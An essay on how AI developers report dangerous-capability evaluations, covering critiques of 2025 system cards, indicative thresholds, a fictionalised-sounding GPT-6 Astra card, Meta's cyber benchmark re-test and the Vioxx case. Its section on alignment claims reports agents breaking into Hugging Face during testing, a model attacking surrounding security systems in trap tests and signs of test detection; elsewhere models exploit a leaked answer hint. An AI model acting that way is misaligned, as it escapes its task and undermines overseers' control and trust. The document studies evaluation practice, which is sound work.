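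### Stein-Perlman's critique of the 2025 reports

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued that companies' reports mostly didn't support their safety claims. His main complaint was that the models' results often looked strong, but the companies usually didn't explain why such results indicated safety. He gave a biological and a cyber example for each of three companies.

OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, a capability that would have put them at its High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It called one nearly saturated, and o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 had the dangerous capability, and they certainly didn't rule it out. OpenAI did not explain how it decided that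 the model was near the threshold and not past it.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but gave results only for six multiple-choice tests. Readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

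Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the "thresholds of concern". It gave thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests the verdict depended on. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds absurd, one for a trial of how much the model helps people and the other for a set of questions about bioweapons. Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That is weak support for the verdict on Sonnet 4, because a model less capable than Opus 4 could still be dangerous.

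His most awkward example for Anthropic concerns LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic called its version of the test saturated and wrote that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". In its next report, on Claude 4, Anthropic used LAB-Bench again and noted that its models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier statement. If the test could no longer rule anything out, a score below the threshold shouldn't have reassured anyone. Anthropic may have had a good reason to use the test again, such as a change to the questions or threshold, but it needed to tell readers what had changed.

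The cyber examples mostly concern capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges, but it never specified what would have been sufficient. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without internet access. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google's cyber results were low enough to suggest safety, but Google hadn't stated its thresholds either.

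Anthropic named two sets of network challenges as its key indicators for catastrophic cyber risk. On one, Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of the four. On the other, which uses simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three networks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic considered catastrophic risk ruled out. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic properly explained how it got from a score to a conclusion about risk. It said that real systems run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated break-ins, so a model that couldn't consistently solve a certain class of simpler challenges was unlikely to be much help in a real attack.

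Reed and colleagues found that all three companies' reports lacked falsification conditions, which gives the critique independent support. That support is stronger because they sent each company its assessment and considered any disagreements before publishing. Even a developer that publishes detailed results can fail to explain what would have changed its mind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, credits Anthropic with a "high level of detail" on biology and chemistry, including more than ten evaluations over 16 pages.

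The critique does not show that the companies' verdicts were wrong. A score above the expert average on a test that is much easier than making a weapon is only modest evidence of danger, so OpenAI may have been right that o3 fell just short of High. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives said upcoming models would soon reach that threshold. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already used predetermined thresholds internally, so some of the reasoning that seemed to be missing was probably just unpublished. Stein-Perlman himself said that some of the choices he found dubious might be justified.

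### The case for judgement

Companies can reasonably defend their reluctance to state fixed conditions. Evidence about a biological threat can include exam scores, agent tasks, trials with novices and the impressions of specialists who have put questions to the model, and there is no accepted formula for combining these. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little consensus on how to interpret evaluation results or use them in decisions. They add that developers are often best placed to interpret the results because they know both the model and the tests. Reed and colleagues also accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

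Cut-offs chosen in advance can also turn out to be wrong. OpenAI used to count a protein-binding test towards its Critical threshold for biology. The model saw five candidate proteins, only one of which bound to the target, and wasn't told how many did. After surveying 20 experts, OpenAI set 30% as the level of concern. It later read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of Astra had inferred that there was only one right answer from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". If the cut-off had been binding, OpenAI might have had to classify a model as dangerous because of this flaw in the test.

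The final version of Astra scored 0% on this test. A model that picked one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, so something other than weak biology probably caused the zero. A rule that treated any score below 30% as proof of safety would still have accepted this score. OpenAI has now retired the test, along with one on DNA design in which other AI models scored the results. It worried that a better score on the DNA test might only mean that the model being tested was copying the scoring models' mistakes.

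These are good reasons not to bind a company to a cut-off, but they don't justify keeping the cut-off secret. Outsiders can follow what went wrong with the protein test only because OpenAI published the threshold, the score and its reasons for abandoning the test.

Reed and colleagues propose that companies publish *indicative thresholds* before testing, which are results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. If a model crosses them, the company can still conclude that the model is safe, and it can revise the thresholds as it learns more. A company could raise its thresholds every time a model crossed them, but outsiders would have a record of the changes and could see whether they always favoured release. Under this system, Anthropic would have had to record its change of mind about LAB-Bench, and readers could have asked why it had brought the test back.

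### Three claims about GPT-6 Astra

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, has indicative thresholds of this kind, though not for every claim. In biology, OpenAI hypothesizes that novices are held back mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially in troubleshooting and *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people pick up by doing the work. It uses four tests of these skills for its High threshold. On three of them, the indicative threshold is the 80th percentile of expert scores. On the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score a person would get by always choosing the experts' most common answer.

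| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above the threshold and treats Astra as High "precautionarily". It adds that studies of people working in real laboratories might eventually change this conclusion. This is a large improvement on what Stein-Perlman found in 2025, because readers know what the tests stand for, where the numbers come from and what kind of evidence could change the conclusion.

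OpenAI doesn't explain how many tests a model has to pass, and the number could matter. Astra passed three tests only if refusals count as successes. Otherwise it passed two, because it refused many of the tacit knowledge questions. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated and may retire them, which would leave one test above its threshold and one below.

The harder claim is that Astra remains below Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. For this claim, OpenAI uses four tests of biological prediction, three of them new and based on unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model is given the effects of about half of some 400 mutations on a human protein and predicts the rest. OpenAI argues that this task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a poor result may indicate that the model lacks the dangerous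 capability, which is the reasoning behind a rule-out score. Astra scored 0.40 on this test, below the threshold of 0.60, and also fell short on the other three. It came closest when predicting which variants of a viral shell will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

OpenAI says the thresholds for the three new tests are difficult to set. It bases them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to change them. It also describes all its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. A lower bound is enough to support a claim that a model has reached a threshold, but a claim that it hasn't also requires some idea of how much higher the true figure could be.

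In cybersecurity, OpenAI made the opposite kind of claim, that Astra had reached Critical. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* only that it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, it had run more tests and considered the threshold met.

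OpenAI's best evidence comes from Astra's attacks on real software, which staff supervised but didn't guide. Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The staff then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through an operating system's defences within 12 hours. OpenAI gives less weight to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws, because the model may have seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another that it remembered.

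A sceptic could argue that a browser and an operating system aren't "many" critical systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI doesn't specify which results would have kept the model below Critical. The omission does little harm here, because OpenAI chose the more cautious classification and added safeguards. It would matter much more if OpenAI had to argue that a later model fell below the same threshold.

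OpenAI's claim that Astra does not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement is the least well supported. One of its tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of 41. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold but doesn't give the threshold in the text, so it must be between 33 and 41 bugs. The 95% interval for 32 of 41 runs from about 63% to 88%, so if the threshold is 80% or 85%, Astra could have scored below it by chance. OpenAI's reasoning is that Astra still fails some difficult debugging tasks, but this would be true of any model that scored less than 100%.

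| OpenAI's claim about Astra | Threshold | Reasoning | What would have changed the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology | A number for each of four tests | Explained, with expert scores | Laboratory studies might, but OpenAI names no specific result |
| Below Critical in biology | A number for each of four tests, mostly provisional | Explained, with the limits of the tests | Higher scores, but not on how many tests |
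| Critical in cybersecurity | Two conditions in words | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Not stated |
| Below High in AI self-improvement | No number in the text | Some debugging tasks remain unsolved | Not stated |

Stein-Perlman's critique thus applies much less to OpenAI's biological claims than it once did, but it still applies to the claim about AI research. That area may be harder to measure. For example, applying Anthropic's criterion, a sustained doubling of AI progress attributable to AI, requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI and deciding how long the increase must last. A company could still publish a falsification condition by naming the measure of progress, the period of comparison and the result that would count as a doubling.

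### Arguments from an earlier model

Anthropic often argues that a model is low-risk by comparing it with another of its models. In May 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 relies on Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

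Such an argument can be sound. If Anthropic was right about the earlier model, and the new one is no more capable in the relevant area and has equally good safeguards, the new one should be no more dangerous. Each of these conditions needs evidence. Evidence about overall capability isn't enough, since a model could be weaker on average but better at virology. The comparison also adds nothing to the evidence about the earlier model, so it gives a reader who doubted that verdict no reason to accept the new one.

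McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect when developers judge models only against other models. Suppose the developer in the example released a new model every month, and each answered three more questions correctly than the last. The score would rise from 48 to 84 in a year, and every month the developer could truthfully report a small change. Anthropic claims that Opus 5 is *no more* capable than Fable 5, which avoids this problem. The claim that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 is more exposed to it. A fixed threshold would prevent the drift, even if the company could openly revise it.

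Anthropic also puts some of its reasoning in separate risk reports. It published a report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 and added links to it in the system card. The card was already public by 6 February, when Anthropic corrected it, so readers had it for at least four days before they could read the fuller argument. One review of the card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, supports the decision to release the model with the safeguards Anthropic chose, but argues that the company's process is breaking down and can't be relied on to get the right answer for Opus 5. Publishing the reasons for a decision lets critics object to poor reasoning, even when the decision is right, before the next, more dangerous model.

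*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* covers the company's capability thresholds, which Google calls "critical capability levels". Google also has an alert threshold for cyber capabilities, which warns that a model has become more capable without requiring a verdict. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's report from February 2026, that model reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. To check that the model is below the critical level, readers would also need to know how far apart the two levels are. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind defined cyber risk by how much a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks, so the company would have to explain how it converts scores on hacking challenges into costs.

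### Claims about alignment

Developers also use tests to support claims about how a model will behave. These claims are harder to establish because behaviour tests have no real equivalent of a rule-out score. A model that fails an easy test of ability will probably fail a harder one too, but a model that behaves well in an easy test may still behave badly under more pressure or when given a more tempting opportunity.

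In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then turned the hardest tasks from that evaluation into traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment, and Astra never did. *Path to Astra* makes clear that both figures describe behaviour without cyber safeguards. OpenAI's launch announcement had reported a similar comparison without making clear whether safeguards were in place.

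These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this kind of situation. In a separate simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Neither result shows that Astra will stay within its limits in every setting. On 9 September, six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI revised it to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI asked readers to consider the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and signs that the model can detect when it is being tested. It also clarified how the traps related to Astra's training, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of trap without becoming more trustworthy in general.

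OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely. It could make that requirement a falsification condition by publishing, before the next model is ready, which tests it will use and how many failures would block the model's use.

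## The case for publishing in detail

A developer could state its falsification conditions, run its tests well and keep all of this in an internal file. The argument that it should publish the details has four premises:

1. People outside the company bear much of the risk from its models, and some of them act on its claims about safety.
2. They can't judge those claims without the method and the reasoning.
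3. Outside scrutiny finds errors that the company's own staff miss.
4. Open publication reaches reviewers whom the company would not have chosen.

Someone who doubts that outsiders would find many errors could still support publishing evaluations in detail, on the grounds that people at risk are entitled to see the evidence.

### Who needs the evidence

If a model helped someone spread a virus, most of the victims would be people who had never used the model. Few people read model reports, but some outsiders do act on the company's claims, including officials deciding whether to intervene, biosecurity staff deciding what to prepare for, and organisations deciding whether to install the model.

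Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* argues that without binding regulation, transparency is the only workable check on AI companies. California has since passed a disclosure law, but no American regulator has to approve a model before its release. A sceptic could argue that independent experts need to see the evidence but the public doesn't, since people take medicines without seeing the trial data because a regulator has reviewed it. If a regulator had to approve AI models and had the staff to examine the tests properly, the need for independent review would be a much weaker reason for full publication.

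### What a bare finding leaves out

Meta's tests of its Llama 3 models illustrate the second premise. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which volunteers attempted hacking challenges. Help from the largest Llama 3 model did not significantly raise their completion rate compared with having a search engine. The paper also lists each test's limitations, and warns that success rates in this trial varied so much that it could detect only large effects. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit to attackers but provides little evidence about a moderate one. Without that warning, a reader would have concluded too much from the finding.

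Outsiders who want to test a model themselves, rather than rely on the developer's report, usually have to wait until its release, and then they get the version with safeguards. If the weights are free to download, as Llama 3's are, anyone can remove the safeguards, but by then the developer can't take the model back.

Publishing results can be useful even when a developer doesn't explain its conclusion. Transformer quotes an independent analysis of OpenAI's tests of o1-preview. The analyst couldn't tell from the multiple-choice results whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and added, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." Because OpenAI had published the results, the analyst could at least see how weak the evidence was.

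### The Meta re-test

AI Lab Watch's claim that other researchers raised the success rate on some of Meta's cyber tests from 5% to 100% is partly wrong, because the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and did not re-test any Meta model. The claim is therefore weaker evidence for the third premise than it appears.

For *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) wrote software that generates small programs with security flaws for a model to exploit. One set of tests concerned buffer overflows, in which an input is too long for the memory set aside for it and spills into adjacent memory. The model had to find an input that would change a particular value. It got 1 point for setting the value correctly and 0.5 for overwriting it with something else, so the "5%" is an average score of 0.05, not the share of tests solved. From results like this, the Meta researchers concluded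 that language models were far from doing well on the benchmark and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their current state.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for software flaws at Google's Project Zero, thought Meta's test was unrealistically hard. The model saw the program's source code but had to answer without writing out any reasoning or trying its answer on the program. In their own version, they gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a tool for running Python scripts, and let it take up to 16 steps. They also repeated Meta's version for comparison.

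| GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's set-up, repeated by Google | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With tools and room to reason | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement came from the tools and the reasoning, and the rest came from extra attempts. Extra attempts alone would not have been enough, because every success in Google's repeats of Meta's set-up earned only half marks. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected scores from that approach to level off at about 0.50.

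Glazunov and Brand also found a flaw that inflated some scores in another set of tests, where the model had to crash a program by exploiting a memory error. Many of the programs also crashed when they read an unexpected character, a much easier solution that Meta had not intended. When Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

AI Lab Watch goes too far in calling Meta's reasoning "totally wrong". Meta did badly underestimate how well models could do on its benchmark, but Glazunov and Brand agreed that models needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. In these tests there is always a flaw, and the model knows how its input reaches the program, whereas much of the work in real software is finding out where to look.

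Glazunov and Brand could do all this because Bhatt and colleagues had released the code and test materials under an open licence. A dispute from the same year shows the problem with not releasing such materials. According to Wan and colleagues, Fang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could sometimes exploit known security flaws, but withheld their prompts and test set on ethical grounds. Another researcher, Rohlf, suggested that the model might only have been applying exploits others had already published. Without the prompts and tests, outsiders can't rerun the experiment to find out who is right.

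The re-test is weaker evidence that publication changes what developers do. Wan and colleagues acknowledged Google's result a month later and noted that giving models tools had improved scores by up to 20 times. They nevertheless tested Llama 3 on similar problems without such tools and left better elicitation to future work. Llama 3's largest version beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23% on these problems, which raised the question of how well it would do with a debugger, but Meta released the model without answering it. A month may have been too short to redo the tests, but Meta could have delayed the release.

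Private sharing can produce a quicker response. SecureBio's confidential tests led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before release. This suggests that a few well-chosen reviewers might be enough, which counts against the fourth premise. But Meta would hardly have picked employees of Google, a direct competitor, to review its benchmark. A company that chooses its own reviewers also has to guess which kinds of expertise will matter. SecureBio needed access to an unreleased model, while Glazunov and Brand needed only Meta's code and models that were already available. Outside reviewers with private access and readers of published material can each find problems that the other can't.

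### Conflicts of interest

Developers find many errors without outside help. OpenAI discovered the variable name that gave away the answer in its protein test. But because low scores permit release, a company may look harder for errors that raise scores than for errors that lower them. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

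Selective checking can distort results even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose a company runs ten tests for dangerous capabilities, and faults make two of the scores too high and two too low. Just before the launch, staff investigate the high scores because they are alarming, and correct both faults. They have no particular reason to investigate the low scores, so the two remaining errors both make the model look safer than it is. Outsiders who can see how the company ran all ten tests may well start with the low scores.

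Companies sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money, as OpenAI did when it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. A company could benefit from exaggerating a danger, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check a company's conclusions, but readers can't infer from it whether those conclusions overstate or understate the danger.

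The critics have interests too. Google competes with Meta and OpenAI, and its employees might have wanted to show that Meta had run a poor test. Readers don't have to rely on their word, because Glazunov and Brand published scores for each set-up and an example log of the model at work. The conflict-of-interest argument applies to outside evaluators as much as to developers, and both can answer it by publishing their methods.

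### Vioxx

McCaslin and colleagues support their case for detailed reporting with examples from other industries in which companies used flawed or selective evidence to make products look safe. Volkswagen is a poor example because it manipulated the emissions tests themselves, so a longer report from the company would presumably have repeated the false figures in more detail. The painkiller Vioxx is a better example because much of that dispute concerns what a published article left out and how it interpreted what it included.

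Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as a drug that was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes the company's VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with one of those painkillers, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach problems, but about 0.5% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* Because no patients received a placebo, the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, but its protective effect later turned out to be much too small to explain the difference.

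The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000. Five years later, its editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen reported in *Expression of Concern* that three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group, were missing from the data they had received. Merck replied that these had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance. Krumholz and his co-authors point out that the trial had a different cut-off date for stomach problems, and that the article didn't mention the difference. With the three cases included, the risk of a heart attack on Vioxx rises from 4.25 to 5 times the risk on naproxen.

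Merck had also influenced how other researchers interpreted their results. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier Merck-sponsored study of prostacyclin, a substance that helps regulate blood flow and clotting. The academic researchers had written that Vioxx decreased the body's production of prostacyclin. At Merck's request, they wrote instead that the enzyme Vioxx blocks "may play a role" in that production. This weakened the interpretation, so a rule that required Merck to publish its results, but not how it interpreted them, would not have prevented the change.

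The history is more complicated than McCaslin and colleagues' claim that Merck purposely obscured worrying data for five years. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) denied on the company's behalf that it had acted improperly. Mayer (2007), a lawyer for Merck, replied to Krumholz and colleagues that the company had presented the later heart attacks at a public hearing of the US drug regulator, the FDA, in February 2001. He also noted that all four critics had worked for people suing Merck, which they had disclosed. Merck pleaded guilty in 2011 to selling a misbranded drug, but the plea concerned how it promoted Vioxx, not the three missing cases. The Justice Department put the criminal fine at about $322 million, with another $628 million to settle allegations that included false statements about the drug's safety for the heart. Medical Xpress (2011) reported Merck's position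 that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

The missing cases were public within three months of the article, but a doctor who relied on the article alone would not have known about them. Vioxx stayed on the market until September 2004, when a trial with a placebo group showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that more than 80 million people had taken the drug by then, and that it may have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The second figure is the extra risk in the trial multiplied by the number of users. It is probably too high, since many users must have taken the drug for less time than the patients in the trial. *Lessons from the withdrawal of rofecoxib* (Dieppe, Ebrahim and colleagues, 2004) argued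 that companies should disclose harmful effects before a drug is licensed.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Researchers can count heart attacks, which are the harm itself, but a score on a virology test is only indirect evidence about an attack that may never happen. There may never be a decisive trial like the one that ended sales of Vioxx. Some details of a weapons test might also help an attacker, whereas a table of heart attacks can't help anyone cause one. Critics of AI model reports have mostly documented missing details and unexplained conclusions, which is a much milder charge than leaving out known harm.

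### Caution, preparation and better tests

McCaslin and colleagues claim that detailed reports help governments avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. The Meta re-test supports this. Officials who relied on the original buffer overflow score would have worried too little about what models could do with proper tools, while those who relied on the first re-test of memory errors would have worried too much, because the easy crashes had inflated the scores.

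Another claimed benefit of publishing is that it gives other people time to prepare. If a company reports that its models will soon be able to help novices make a biological weapon, others can improve defences first. How much time they get depends more on when the company publishes than on how much it publishes. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Even a thorough report gives no advance warning about a model if it comes out on launch day. Wildeford wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities closer to when they notice them, and a short notice could be enough for that. Details help people decide which defences to prepare, since a model that helps with acquiring materials calls for different defences from one that helps with laboratory work.

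Publication can also improve the tests. Glazunov and Brand set out the principles behind their re-test, such as giving the model room to reason and checking its solutions automatically, so anyone who runs cyber evaluations can adopt them. McCaslin and colleagues expect evaluations to improve through peer review and as companies learn from each other's mistakes. Companies could share some of these lessons privately, but academic researchers and small developers would then have to rediscover them.

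### Disclosure without power

All this information can be useful even if only a few people have the skill and time to use it, as long as they publish what they find. Two people reported the flaws in Meta's benchmark, and three people compared model reports and showed everyone else what those reports leave out. Sceptics doubt that the information would do much good, partly because so few people can use it. The benefit depends on somebody doing this work, which the companies mostly don't pay for and which is hard to keep up when 200-page reports arrive every few weeks.

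The risk of misleading readers is a good objection to long reports but a weaker one to detailed reasoning. Readers may take 200 pages as a sign of careful testing even if none of them explains why the model is safe. The tobacco industry had plenty of published material too, and it used flawed research and selectively funded scientists to promote smoking as safe for decades. But a rule-out score and a falsification condition take up only a few lines, and they make a weak argument easier to spot.

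The more serious objection is that disclosure doesn't make companies accountable unless someone has the power to act on it. AI Lab Watch complains that nothing holds companies responsible for running their tests well or interpreting them properly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that California's disclosure law would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it found in a model already on the market. The group quotes an expert report commissioned by California's governor, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent has to verify what companies claim.

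Defenders of publication can answer that nobody can enforce a commitment or challenge a false claim without knowing what the company said. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts this and calls the California law a good first step, but it wants minimum standards, independent checks and emergency powers to follow. Wildeford, by contrast, presents it as an advantage that disclosure rules don't tell companies what to do. Disclosure could delay the measures the group wants if lawmakers treated it as a substitute for them.

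The Vioxx case suggests that publication can take a long time to have an effect even when a regulator has power to act. The missing heart attacks were public in February 2001. The drug's label got a warning about heart attacks and strokes fourteen months later, in April 2002, and Merck kept selling the drug for more than two years after that. AI developers now replace their models within months, so a similar delay could last longer than a model is in use.

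## Cost and competition

Stein-Perlman wants companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. He thinks this is the most useful part of a detailed report, and he wrote on AI Lab Watch, "That should be easy." Whether it is easy depends on whether a company only has to write down work it has already done, or must also run more tests for the report or delay a release until the report is ready.

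### Writing, testing and waiting

In the running example, the developer's staff already know who wrote the 100 questions, how many times they ran the test and whether the safeguards were on. Writing this down would take a paragraph or two. McCaslin and colleagues designed the STREAM checklist not to take significantly more effort than a rigorous evaluation already requires. In their sample answers, many items needed only a few sentences. To save work, they suggest that a company can copy its description of the feared attack from its safety framework, and that an outside firm that built a test can fill in the items about how it did so.

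Sample answers are easier to write than real ones because the writer can invent the facts. A real company has to collect them from several teams and get approval to publish them. Neither McCaslin and colleagues nor Stein-Perlman estimates how many hours or how much money this takes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on 100 kinds of information, provides a rough indication. Companies had four weeks to prepare their answers, with up to two more on request, so that staff could consult other teams and vet what they released. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy. The four weeks were a deadline, not a measure of the work involved, and most of the 100 items are unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

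Explaining a decision is harder if the company never settled on a reason for it. If five managers approved a release for five different reasons, someone has to work out which of those reasons the company is prepared to defend. That could take much longer than writing a few sentences, but the company ought to do it before the release anyway. Stein-Perlman is therefore probably right about how much work the writing takes, at least for a company that knows why it thinks its model is safe.

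Running further tests takes more work. If the developer in the example has no human baseline, it has to recruit virologists, and thirty of them working for four hours each would spend 120 hours before anyone graded an answer. Testing the model without safeguards may require a special version. Transformer describes human uplift studies as expensive. Stein-Perlman lists better elicitation and "hard accountability" separately, as things he also wants but considers more costly.

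A reporting standard doesn't have to impose this cost. Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline can explain why one wasn't feasible and offer another comparison. Developers would still face some pressure to run more tests, because readers could see what they had left out. A company might dislike disclosure for this reason, but that gives the public little reason to oppose it.

Delay is probably the most expensive of the three. A finished model brings in no sales until its launch, and a rival may launch first. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write their reports to meet aggressive commercial schedules, and that intense time pressure makes the people who run and review the tests more likely to make mistakes. Their checklist includes how long a company allowed for interpreting its results before release. Running a new trial with novices could delay a launch, though adding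 a few sentences of explanation won't.

### Reports tied to a release

Companies usually publish a model report when they release the model, so lawmakers could easily tie further duties to the release. Some researchers think this would be a mistake. If a launch can't go ahead until a report is finished, everyone waiting for the launch will press the safety team to finish it. The team may then do the work badly and neglect something more useful to get it done.

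Release may also be too late, because a company's own staff often use a model before customers can, and during that time someone could steal it or it could misbehave. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during OpenAI's own testing. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before that use becomes widespread. A duty tied to release would never apply to a model that a company kept for itself. This gap would matter most if AI systems began to speed up AI research, because a company's internal models could then be much more capable than any the public had seen.

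Under the proposed alternative, companies would report at regular intervals, such as every three months. The reports would also cover unreleased models that were considerably more capable than the released ones and that staff had used for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, the requirement could apply only above a certain level of capability, and a company could wait a few months before describing an unreleased model to avoid revealing its next product. A milder version would still require a report for each release but give the company a month after the release to publish it.

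If reports come out on a fixed schedule, people may be exposed to a model before a report covers it. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. With reports at the end of each quarter, the public would have relied on results for earlier models for more than seven weeks. Supporters of the proposal accept this as long as models improve gradually and safeguards have some margin. Ideally, the safeguards would be strong enough for any model the company might train in the next six months. If progress became much faster, no realistic margin would be enough, and the reports would have to come more often.

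Regular reports have other drawbacks. A company could stretch the meaning of "considerably more capable" to keep a model out of its report. Outsiders would also lose some leverage, because a late quarterly report wouldn't delay a launch and the company would have less reason to finish it on time. Lawmakers could instead require a report before a company uses a model internally, but this would make the rush worse, and companies would resist describing products they hadn't announced.

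A company could combine the two approaches by publishing a page on launch day with the tests it ran, the main scores and its verdict on each threshold, then giving its full reasoning in a regular report. Anthropic already puts part of its reasoning in separate risk reports. The launch-day page matters because of cases like Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Transformer, outsiders couldn't tell for weeks after its release whether Google had done any safety testing.

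### What rivals could learn

The methods companies use to bring out a model's best performance have commercial value. A prompt or memory system that helps a model complete a hacking challenge may also help it do a customer's work. Private tests are valuable too, because companies have to pay specialists to write the questions, and a rival that obtained the questions could avoid that cost.

The risk that rivals will copy a method is a good reason to withhold exact prompts, training data and most of the questions, but a weak reason to withhold the number of attempts, the kinds of tools the model had or the score that would have caused alarm, since none of these would let a rival copy the method. STREAM doesn't ask for proprietary methods, and California's disclosure law lets companies redact trade secrets. Companies also publish such methods when it suits them. OpenAI explained which two settings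 had nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 because it wanted people to know that the lower score was misleading.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that companies are most secretive about how they build their models, where the commercial argument for secrecy is strongest. They suggest that companies treat their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. IBM disclosed all 34 items in this part of the index, but it probably had less to protect than OpenAI or Google. Its flagship model cost an estimated $10 million to build, and IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model.

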